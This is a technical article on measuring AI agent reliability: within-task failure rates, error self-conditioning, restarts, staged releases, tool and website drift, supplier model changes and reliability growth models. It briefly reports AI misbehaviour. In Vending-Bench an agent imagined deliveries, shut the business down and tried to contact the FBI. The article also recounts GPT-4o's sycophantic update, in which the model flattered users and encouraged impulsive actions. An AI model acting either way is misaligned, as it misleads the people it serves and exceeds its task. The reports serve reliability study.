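Zhao confirmed this suspicion in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) by proving that a curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, can't show that the failure rate falls within tasks. The Weibull shape fitted to the pooled curve is only a lower limit on the shape within each task. Tasks with a shape of 0.6, 1 or 2 could all produce exactly the same pooled curve with a shape of 0.6, given a suitable spread of difficulty. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant failure rate, but the pooled fit still gave a shape of 0.53. Zhao notes that Ord's original half-life paper had mentioned the problem in a footnote.

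Running each task more than once supplies some of the missing information. In Zhao's model each task has a fixed but unknown difficulty $Z$, which multiplies the failure rate in every run of that task. A run of length $t$ succeeds with probability

$$p = \exp\!\left[-Z\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k}\right]$$

where $s$ is a scale and $k$ is now the shape within a task. If two runs of the task are independent, both succeed with probability

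$$p^2 = \exp\!\left[-2Z\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k}\right] = \exp\!\left[-Z\left(\frac{2^{1/k}\,t}{s}\right)^{k}\right]$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the first equation, with $2^{1/k}t$ in place of $t$. So the chance that two runs of the same length both succeed equals the chance that a single run $2^{1/k}$ times as long succeeds. This multiple is 2 for a constant failure rate ($k=1$), 3.2 for a falling rate with $k=0.6$, and 1.4 for a rising rate with $k=2$. An analyst can plot both success curves, measure the horizontal distance between them and solve for $k$.

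For example, on a log-logistic curve with an exponent of 0.8, a single run succeeds half the time on tasks at the 50% horizon. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 33% of the time if the shape within tasks were 0.8, 36% if it were 1 and 43% if it were 2. Closer agreement between runs means that tasks differ more in difficulty, which alone would make the pooled failure rate fall steeply. If the pooled rate falls only moderately, then in this model the failure rate within tasks must be rising and partly offsetting the effect of those differences.

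Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's results, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. Frontier models are defined here as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many of them had a 95% interval for $k$ entirely above 1, which indicates a rising failure rate.

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
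| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed on humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the newer release, the estimated shape using all pairs was 2.2 (interval 1.3 to 3.8). No interval in the main analyses lay entirely below 1, so these analyses did not support the falling failure rate that Hamilton and Ord inferred. Zhao cites an anonymous paper, under review for ICLR 2027, that independently reached a similar conclusion from METR's repeated runs.

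The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. Runs that METR launched together may share a server fault, for example, so their outcomes may agree for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, which would exaggerate $k$. Comparing only runs from different batches removes that problem but leaves enough data for just five frontier models in the newer release. The check in the last row matters more. It excludes tasks whose lengths experts had estimated, and without them none of the ten newer frontier models shows a clear rise. The median estimate of $k$ across all 20 models in the newer release falls from about 1.5 to about 1.3. A gradual rise remains possible, but the result depends on tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than measured.

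### Whether a long task begins like a short one

Both readings of METR's data, falling and rising, also assume that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Without this assumption, an analyst can't treat tasks of different lengths as one survival curve. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for light bulbs, because a bulb that will burn for four hours faces the same first hour as one that will burn for only one. It is less obvious for software work, where a four-hour task may have a larger codebase and more requirements from the start. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption because each task has only one length.

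Zhao therefore built a task that could run for 24 or 48 steps. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second. If the starting digit is 3, the first list begins with 2 and the second begins with 1, the first answer is 7. A program can check the answer at every step, and the 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version.

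Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got all 24 steps of the shorter version right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs when another 24 followed them. It did better on the shorter version for 65 problems, worse for 17 and equally well for 18. Two more experiments on the same model, with new problems, found the same effect. A fourth, on the open model gpt-oss-20b with 48 and 96 steps, found a gap of 31.5 percentage points. Some of its long runs gave no readable answer, but counting all of those as correct would still leave a gap of at least 22.8 points.

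Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao supplied the long lists but asked for only the first 24 answers, accuracy fell almost as much as in the full 48-step task. The longer lists added 144 tokens, far fewer than researchers usually need to lower a model's accuracy with a long input. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop, and asking for more steps accounted for much of the rest.

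So a longer task can be harder from the beginning, and an analyst who sees only final outcomes will mistake the extra difficulty for a failure rate that rises during the run. If this is also true of METR's tasks, the shape parameters above 1 are too high. No one has run METR's tasks at two lengths, so the size of the error is unknown.

The same experiments included a test that avoids the assumption by comparing two points within runs of one length. If a problem has a constant failure rate, the chance of getting 48 steps right is the square of the chance of getting 24 right. If its average rate falls, the chance is higher than the square. In the first experiment, the chance was lower than the square by 49.5 percentage points, averaged over the problems. In the experiment with gpt-oss-20b, the shortfall at 96 steps was 13.2 points. Errors therefore came faster in the second half for at least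 some of the problems. These were single long answers from two fairly small models without tools, so the results show that the failure rate can rise within a run, but not how often this happens among agents.

### Errors counted step by step

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks and used a program to check the results. The tasks were to keep track of several account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, make successive edits to a short string, and follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool call to find each next link. Across the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

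That drop is weaker evidence of wear-out than it seems, because the count appears to include steps after the first error. If an agent miscalculates a balance at step 5 of a 12-step run and carries the wrong figure forward, its accuracy is 100% in the first third of the run and zero in the last, although it made only one mistake. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered once they had erred, so carried errors must account for part of the decline. The failure rate at each step has to be calculated only from runs that were still correct when that step began.

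The chain-following results are more suggestive of wear-out. Qwen2.5-72B always reached its target when it was 2 or 4 links away and succeeded 87% of the time at 8 links. A constant failure rate per link would imply 75% success at 16 links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. This comparison again treats the first half of a long chain as equivalent to a short one. The samples were also small, since every success rate for this task is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs each. That may be why Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% to 33% as the chain grew from 4 links to 16. Across all four tasks, a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success held steady and then dropped sharply at some length. The models tested included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are well behind current ones.

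*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) dealt with carried errors by scoring each step against the model's own previous answer. Models were given a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, they received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A correct addition to a wrong total counted as a correct step. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and accuracy on individual steps declined as the runs went on.

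The decline could have come from the length of the history, whatever it contained, or from the models seeing their own mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at that turn fell steadily further as they inserted more errors. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and larger models were just as prone to it. One explanation they offer is that training teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so errors in the history make further errors more likely.

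Because the researchers chose the errors themselves, their experiment avoids the mixture problem that affects ordinary logs. After a failed edit, the coding agent in the first section eventually succeeded much less often. The failure itself may have lowered its chances, or the agent may have failed first on the harder files. Inserting mistakes at random rules out the second explanation.

Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not affect recent reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models could also carry out far more steps in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, exceeded 100 and GPT-5 exceeded 2,100. Reasoning therefore removes one cause of a rising error rate but not all of them, since the two models in Zhao's experiments also reasoned before answering and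 still made errors faster in the second half of long problems.

Self-conditioning affects the failure rate only under some definitions of failure. If the first wrong step ends a run, later errors aren't counted, and only the effect of length can make the rate rise. If the agent can continue and correct itself, each uncorrected error can raise the chance of another. The errors it recovers from would then appear in clusters in a log.

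Longer simulations are less controlled but more closely resemble real work. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices, for up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average final net worth was $2,218, higher than that of the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run. In that run, the agent acted as if its deliveries had arrived before they had, failed to stock the machine, announced that the business was closing and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. Every model had some runs that broke down, and the agents rarely recovered.

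Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the model's context window filled up and when a run went wrong, and concluded that memory limits did not seem to cause the breakdowns. The scaffold limited the window to the last 30,000 tokens of history, but the model could also keep notes in databases. The paper's evidence is thin, with five runs per model and models from early 2025. The window also stayed full once it had filled, so comparing the two times tests for a sudden effect at that point and could miss a slow loss of useful information afterwards.

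Average tool use also declined over the months of the simulation, which could be mistaken for wear-out. For the two best models, the researchers attribute the decline mostly to runs ending at different times, which left fewer runs in the later averages, although o3-mini also had long idle periods. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, which gives late breakdowns more time to appear.

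### When a restart helps

Ordinary software can also deteriorate during a run, even though its code stays the same. This is usually called software aging. In 1995 Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories described how continuously running programs may slow down and eventually crash as they fail to release memory they no longer need or accumulate small errors in their data. They proposed stopping the program at a convenient time and restarting it in a clean state, which they called software rejuvenation.

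An agent's history is a similar accumulation, and a new run with an empty history is a similar restart. Whether it helps depends on how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose an unbroken run on a task succeeds with probability $p$, and the operator splits it into $n$ equal parts, each with a fresh start. If the handover between parts never goes wrong, the whole job succeeds with probability

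$$p_{\text{split}} = p^{\,n^{1-k}}$$

For a job with a 50% chance of success, one restart halfway raises the chance to 71% if the shape parameter is 2. The restart makes no difference if the parameter is 1, and it lowers the chance to 40% if the parameter is 0.6, because the agent goes through its riskiest period twice. An operator who took 0.6 from a pooled curve would therefore avoid restarts that might help.

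Some evidence suggests that restarts can work. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step problem, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its failure rate dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, about the same as for the first 24 steps of a short problem. The new prompt also had shorter lists, so the improvement may not have come from clearing the earlier reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also found much higher accuracy at turn 100 when they replaced a model's history with an error-free one.

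In both cases the researchers supplied the correct answers up to that point. An agent in service has to write its own handover notes, and a wrong balance in them carries over after the restart. The agent may also have discarded the reasoning needed to understand its notes, whereas a conventional program can reload its data from a file. Discarding old history is riskier still. Mittal gave models a shortened history and a record of the current state, and each doubling of the number of steps halved their odds of success. When the models kept their full history, each doubling cut the odds by about a third. The best place to restart is therefore where a program or a person can verify the work so far, such as after a passing test suite or a reconciled account.

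### A check for one's own agent

To look for early failures and wear-out, an operator can add checkpoints within each run of an ordinary test, run each task several times and plot each type of task separately. For example, an agent might enter supplier invoices into an accounting system in batches of 40. After every 10 invoices, a program compares the entries with the correct ones and records the first checkpoint with an error. The program should check a saved copy so that the agent gets no feedback it would lack in real use. The failure rate for each interval is the number of runs that first go wrong in that interval divided by the number that were still correct when it began. Counting in invoices rather than human minutes avoids the uneven time scale that affects METR's data.

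A clear rise in the plot is enough to show that the failure rate goes up in at least some batches, because mixing tasks with constant or falling rates can only produce a falling curve. Interpreting a falling plot also requires the repeated runs.

Suppose the test has 20 batches with 10 runs each. Half the batches contain clean, printed invoices and half contain messy scans, though the analyst doesn't know this. The table gives the expected results in two scenarios, using only the checkpoints at 20 and 40 invoices.

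| | Clean batches | Messy batches | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct after 20 invoices | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Correct after 40, if the rates stay constant | 81 | 16 | 97 |
| Correct after 40, if both rates rise | 72 | 14 | 86 |

If the failure rate is constant for each kind of batch, the share of runs that fail drops from 35% in the first half to 25% in the second, purely because the two kinds are mixed. If both rates rise, the share still drops slightly, from 35% to 34%, even though the agent is getting worse on both kinds.

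The repeated runs can be used to tell the two scenarios apart. The analyst estimates each batch's chance of being correct at 20 invoices, squares it, and averages the squares. Here the average is (0.81 + 0.16)/2, or 48.5%, which is the share of runs that should be correct at 40 invoices if every batch has a constant rate. In the first scenario, exactly that share is correct, 97 of 200. In the second, only 86 of 200 are, or 43%. Squaring the pooled figure of 65% instead would give 42%, and the agent would appear to improve as it works in both scenarios.

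When $K$ of a batch's $n$ runs are correct at the halfway point, the analyst should estimate the squared chance as $K(K-1)/[n(n-1)]$, because $(K/n)^2$ is too high on average. The standard error of the comparison in this example is about 3 percentage points, so a shortfall of 5.5 points is suggestive but not conclusive. Four times as many runs, spread over new batches, would halve the standard error. Resampling whole batches, as for the MTBF, gives an interval that accounts for the repeated runs.

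This test can detect a rise in the failure rate but can't prove a fall, since a rise in some batches may cancel out a fall in others. To look for genuine early failures, the operator can run a few batches 100 times each. Plotting each batch separately avoids mixing tasks, although runs may still differ in the approach the agent chooses at the start. If a batch's plot starts high and drops, an early check followed by a rerun is worthwhile. If early failures occur only because certain batches nearly always fail, a rerun will usually fail too, so those batches should go to a member of staff.

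If the rate rises, the operator should also run some batches of 20 invoices twice, once as a complete job and once as the first half of a 40-invoice job. If the agent does worse on them in the longer job, the size of its input is causing the problem, and smaller batches should help. If it does equally well on the first 20 in both jobs but fails more often on the next 20, the operator can run those 20 separately. Better results would then point to the accumulated history as the cause, while equally poor results would mean that those invoices are harder.

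## Following the failure rate over months in service

An agent starts each run fresh, but its configuration may stay in service for months. A monthly chart of the configuration's failure rate can look like a bathtub curve, although nothing in the configuration ages the way hardware does.

### Early failures and wear-out in a disk fleet

In *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, Backblaze, a cloud storage company with 13 years of drive records, plots annual failure rates against drive age at three dates.

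| Analysis | Drives in the fleet | Highest annual failure rate | Age at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 35,000 (in 2014) | 13.7% | 3 years 3 months |
| 2021 | About 207,000 | 14.2% | 7 years 9 months |
| 2025 | About 317,000 | 4.3% | 10 years 3 months |

The 2013 plot came closest to a bathtub curve. By 2025 the early excess of failures had almost vanished. Drives in their first year failed at about 1.3% a year, roughly the same rate as the whole fleet. The rate now stays fairly even for most of a drive's life and then climbs steeply.

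Part of the improvement comes from the way Backblaze runs its fleet. In its early years, the company bought many consumer drives and removed them from their casings, which may have damaged some. It also now retires some drives that still work. If it tends to pick those it expects to fail, the old drives that remain will make the model look more reliable than it is. Only drives bought by 2015 can have reached the age of ten, so the right side of the curve describes older models than the left side.

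Still, individual drives do wear out. An old drive is more likely to fail than a new one doing the same work in the same room.

### From burn-in to staged release

Burn-in moves early failures from the customer's premises to the factory. Suppose 50 of 1,000 circuit boards have a poor solder joint and fail at a rate of 1% per hour, while the other 950 fail at 10 per million hours. After a week of continuous running, about 41 of the weak boards have failed, along with one or two good ones. The share of weak boards among those still working drops from 5% to 1%, although no individual board has become more reliable.

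This works only because the boards differ. Copies of one agent configuration share the same faults, so running them for a week can't identify better copies to ship. If developers fix a fault found during that week, the improvement comes from the repair, which is reliability growth. The failure rate may also fall without any repair if users learn which requests the agent gets wrong and stop sending them.

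Operators can instead limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it in stages. The new version first handles a small share of the work, perhaps 1%, while the old version handles the rest. The operator compares the two over the same period, so any change in the work affects both. The operator decides beforehand how many failures will stop the release, and expands the new version's share only if it passes.

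Suppose the old version fails in 2% of runs, and the operator wants to know if the new one fails in 4%. A workable rule is to stop the release if 20 failures occur within the first 650 runs. A 2% failure rate would produce 13 failures on average, and a 4% rate would produce 26. By the binomial distribution, the operator would wrongly stop the release 4% of the time if the failure rate were still 2%, and would correctly stop it 91% of the time if the rate had doubled.

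The operator can watch this count continuously without causing extra false alarms, because a count that has reached 20 can't drop back. A version that fails 4% of the time reaches 20 failures after 500 runs on average, and one that fails 20% of the time does so after 100. Testing for a significant difference every day and stopping at the first positive result would cause more false alarms.

If a service with a million runs a day sends 1% of them to a new version, that version completes 650 runs in about an hour and a half. A service with 10,000 runs a month would need six and a half months, so it should split its runs evenly between the versions. The old version's failure rate is then also estimated from a small sample, so the service needs about 1,250 runs of each version, which takes eight days. Rare failures take longer to detect in either case. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes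 about 13,000 runs of the new version, even when the old rate is known precisely.

### How the environment changes around an agent

An agent can start failing more often after release even if its operator changes nothing. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server describe its tools to a model. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly hosted MCP servers weekly for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, mainly because of compatibility problems after updates.

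For every 100 servers that worked at the start, about 72 worked at the end. If servers fail independently, an agent that needs four of them has about a 26% chance that all four still work after those eleven weeks. The sample came from keyword searches on a public hosting platform, so a company's own tools may well last longer.

A tool can keep working but change how it behaves. Liu and colleagues also traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. To measure the effect on agents, they had a language model rewrite the tools of 123 servers, using 11 kinds of change seen in real updates. They then tested 12 models on 201 tasks with the original and rewritten tools. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused the decline, while removing superfluous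 ones made almost no difference. Because the updates were simulated, these figures show the size of the effect but not how quickly it would build up in service.

Even edits that leave a tool's function unchanged can cause failures. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested renamed parameters, outdated examples in tool descriptions and extra tools that the task did not need. A validator, which is a program that checks whether a tool call has the right format, could detect most of the resulting failures in the paper's main model, Qwen3.5-9B. An operator who logs rejected calls for each tool can therefore notice many such changes without rerunning a benchmark.

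Websites change too. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a set of web tasks published in 2023, had become invalid or had outdated reference solutions. An agent may still complete a task whose reference solution is outdated by finding another route through the redesigned site.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) isolated the effect of redesign by building an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web, with the same tasks and data. Qwen-3 VL 8B, working from screenshots with labelled elements, succeeded at 2.6% of tasks on the oldest design and 21.4% on the fourth. When it read the page's code instead, its success rate stayed between 20.4% and 27.8% across the designs. People scored 97.1% on every design.

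Training an agent on one website design can make it perform worse on others. A smaller model, Qwen-3 4B, scored 22.0% on the oldest design and 18.8% on a modern one before training. After Ishmam and Marino trained it on the oldest design alone with their own method, it scored 23.0% and 9.7%. These are small open models, and the designs differ far more than a site usually changes in a few months. But an operator who tunes an agent closely to today's websites may similarly improve it on those sites while making it perform worse once they change.

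The tasks an agent is given can also change, as when disputed refunds became more common in the shop example. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

### When the supplier changes the model

Most operators rent their model from a supplier, who can change the model or the machines that run it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers offer particular models. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities it returned for possible next tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the model, software or hardware has changed.

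Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at that constant rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of at least one in a year. The rate varied widely between suppliers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, which gives an upper 95% limit of 0.43 per endpoint per year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. The researchers asked four suppliers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details.

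The test doesn't show whether a change made the answers better or worse. It also needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to detect changes without access to the model itself and tries it on 131 endpoints. Suppliers also retire models, and operators must then switch to another.

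Some changes have affected very large numbers of users at once. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

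OpenAI had tested the update offline and in a trial with a small number of users, much like the first stage of a staged release. The offline results looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new model, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake, because users' approval was the wrong measure. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it believes made the model more agreeable.

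Anthropic's problems that summer took longer to detect. Its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from 5 August to 4 September, and that the effect grew from 29 August. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and two other models from 26 August to 5 September. The company opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared, and declared it resolved on 17 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the degradation, eventually traced to three bugs, at first looked like normal variation in performance.

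A fault that affects a small share of requests can pass for normal variation. Suppose a bug raises the failure rate from 4% to 30%, but only for 1% of requests. The overall rate rises to 4.26%, which a slightly harder mix of requests could also cause. Separate failure rates for each model version and type of hardware would make such a bug much easier to see. Anthropic, which was serving Claude on three hardware platforms, credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) argues that users notice declining quality long before monitoring systems do.

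Suppliers can also change the scaffold. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made the company's coding agent worse. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning for five weeks, and for four days it told the model to keep its answers very short. The third change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent lost its record of why it had taken its earlier steps.

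That bug stayed in service for 15 days. It had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle. Short test runs would have missed it, however many were done. A staged release therefore needs a minimum duration, often called a soak period, as well as a minimum number of runs. Anthropic has promised soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the agent less capable.

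The instruction to write short answers showed no sign of harm in several weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. A team needs about 3,200 independent runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a drop this small, for example from a success rate of 80% to 77%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Retesting instead of replacing

Most agents do not wear out, although all of these changes could look like wear-out on a monthly chart. A worn disk fails because it is old, and a new disk works better. An agent installed this morning fails as often as an identical one installed a year ago, because both use the same websites and the same model. Its failure rate depends on the calendar date, not on its age. The rate may also jump overnight, or fall. Ishmam and Marino's screenshot-reading agent did eight times better on the fourth website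 design than on the oldest one.

"Mismatch with the environment" describes the problem better. The main exception is an agent that keeps notes between runs, because errors can build up in one installation's notes and a fresh copy would start without them.

Replacing parts at a fixed age makes sense when they wear out, but replacing an agent with an identical copy achieves nothing. Operators should instead retest agents on a schedule, as building managers do with fire alarms, whose faults may stay hidden until someone tests them. To find the cause of a rise in failures, operators can run the same tasks once with saved copies of the tools and websites and once with the live ones.

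| Saved copies | Live tools and websites | Failure rate in service | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The supplier changed the model |
| Unchanged | Worse | Worse | A tool, website or data format changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | The work changed |

The best interval between retests balances their cost against the cost of undetected faults. If harmful changes arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ and each retest finds any that have occurred, a change goes unnoticed for about half the interval $\tau$. With a cost of $c$ per retest and $d$ per month for an undetected change, the total monthly cost and the interval that minimises it are approximately

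$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda d \tau}{2}, \qquad \tau^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda d}}$$

For the service with 10,000 runs a month, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% adds 200 failures a month, which cost $4,000 if staff spend $20 on each. A retest of 650 runs at 10 cents each costs $65. If such rises happened 0.86 times a year, the average rate for all suspected changes in the study by Chauvin and colleagues, the best interval between retests would be about 20 days. If only one in ten of those suspected changes were harmful, it would be about two months.

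Cheap checks can lead to an earlier retest. The hourly one-letter test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but it detects only changes on the supplier's side. For other changes, a rise in rejected tool calls is a useful sign that a retest is needed.

The test tasks also need maintenance. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how two developers of web agents handled an ageing public test set. One excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. The other made tasks easier, for instance by accepting a recipe rated 4.5 stars where the original required five. An operator who edits a retest in this way will record a lower failure rate even if the agent hasn't improved.

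The developers of another web benchmark, presented in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), have committed to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals. They log every edit as a new version and archive the old one. An operator who does the same can run the agent on both versions on the day of the switch, leaving out tasks that no longer work. Apart from chance, any difference between the two scores then comes from the edited tasks, and the operator can allow for it when comparing later results with earlier ones.

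## Tracking whether fixes make the agent more reliable

After each failure in a test, developers can look for the cause, change the agent and continue testing. If the changes work, failures become rarer, which engineers call reliability growth. An ordinary MTBF shows this poorly, because dividing total test hours by total failures averages the latest version with the worse ones before it. A growth model instead fits a curve to the times at which failures occurred. Developers can use the end of the curve to estimate the current version's reliability, and extend the curve to forecast how much more testing and fixing the agent would need to reach a target.

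*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes the cycle behind these models. Each fault causes failures at random while the software is in use. After a failure, developers try to remove the fault that caused it. The software then goes back into use until a failure reveals another fault.

Manufacturers record failures in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). For an agent, each entry needs the exposure so far, the version, the presumed cause and the change made in response. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts retraining, revised policies and tighter limits on an agent's permissions as repairs.

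### What each model assumes about a fix

In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted failures per hour against hours of testing for several kinds of equipment, with both scales logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model at AMSAA, a US Army analysis agency. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures up to time $t$ and the failure rate at that time are

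$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta}, \qquad N'(t) = \lambda\beta t^{\beta-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ only sets the scale. Failures become rarer if $\beta$ is below 1 and more frequent if it is above 1. The formula resembles a Weibull failure rate, but $t$ is the total testing time across all versions, not progress through one run.

Crow-AMSAA describes a pattern without explaining it, whereas the Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 starts from the faults themselves. A program begins with $N$ faults, each of which adds the same amount $\phi$ to the failure rate, and each fix removes one of them. Before the $i$-th failure, the rate is

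$$z_i = \phi\,(N - i + 1)$$

With 10 faults that each add 0.01 failures per hour, the MTBF starts at 10 hours. It rises to 20 hours after five fixes and 100 hours after nine, and the tenth fix leaves no faults in the program.

The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 is a smooth version of the same idea. The expected number of failures by time $t$ is

$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt})$$

where $a$ is the number of failures that unlimited testing would produce and $b$ is the rate at which each remaining fault comes to light. The curve rises steeply at first and levels off at $a$.

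In the Musa-Okumoto model of 1984, each fix lowers the failure rate by the same percentage rather than the same amount:

$$m(t) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 + \lambda_0\theta t)$$

The starting rate is $\lambda_0$, and a $\theta$ of 0.1 means that each fix cuts the rate by about 10%. Early fixes therefore lower the rate the most, and some faults always remain.

Bev Littlewood, a British statistician, objected to the assumption that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later fixes reduce the failure rate by less and less. In Edward Adams's 1984 study of large IBM software products, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use, and only about 2% caused failures more often than once in 50 years.

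Suppose an agent has two faults that each cause a failure every 50 hours on average and 98 that each cause one every 5,000 hours. Its MTBF starts at 17 hours. After 200 hours of testing with perfect repairs, developers have fixed about six faults, usually including both of the frequent ones, and the MTBF has tripled to 51 hours. In another 200 hours they fix about four more, but the MTBF rises only to 55 hours, much less than it would if every fix helped equally.

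Littlewood and John Verrall proposed a model that also allows for bad fixes. Tian (2023) presents it in *Software Reliability and Safety*, with the failure rate after each fix drawn at random from a gamma distribution. The average interval before the $i$-th failure is $\psi(i)/(\alpha-1)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant above 1 and $\psi(i)$ rises with each fix. Intervals therefore lengthen on average, although any single fix may make the program worse.

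### Fitting the models to eight failures

Suppose a company tests a purchasing agent for 500 hours. The agent fails after 5, 12, 30, 60, 110, 190, 300 and 450 hours, and developers change it after each failure before resuming the test. Five of the eight failures came in the first 110 hours and only one after hour 300, so the agent appears to be getting more reliable. But with so few failures, the analyst should check for a trend before fitting any curve.

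The Laplace test compares the average failure time with the middle of the test. If the failure rate were constant, the failures would scatter evenly over the 500 hours and average about 250. Here the average is 145 hours. With $n$ failures in $T$ hours, the test statistic is

$$U = \frac{\bar t - T/2}{T\sqrt{1/(12n)}} = \frac{144.6 - 250}{51.0} = -2.07$$

If the failure rate were constant, a value this low would occur about 2% of the time. Another test, suited to the Crow-AMSAA curve, uses the statistic $2\sum\ln(T/t_i)$, where $t_i$ are the failure times. Here it equals 32.7. With a constant failure rate, the statistic would follow a chi-square distribution with $2n = 16$ degrees of freedom and exceed 32.7 less than 1% of the time.

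Both tests assume that failures are independent and that the work is similar throughout. If the company ran its hardest tasks first, failures would become less frequent even if the agent had not improved, so the company should run the tasks in random order. If the failures at 5, 12 and 30 hours all came from one misconfigured tool, the analyst should count them as one event. The chance of seeing a trend this strong if the failure rate were constant then rises from under 1% to about 7%.

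With the original eight failures, the Crow-AMSAA estimates are

$$\hat\beta = \frac{n}{\sum \ln(T/t_i)} = \frac{8}{16.37} = 0.49, \qquad \text{current MTBF} = \frac{T}{n\hat\beta} = \frac{62.5}{0.49} \approx 128 \text{ hours}$$

The cumulative MTBF is 500 hours divided by eight failures, or 62.5 hours. The model's estimate of the agent's current MTBF is about twice that. If growth continued at the same pace, the agent's MTBF would reach 250 hours after about 1,350 more hours of testing and seven more failures.

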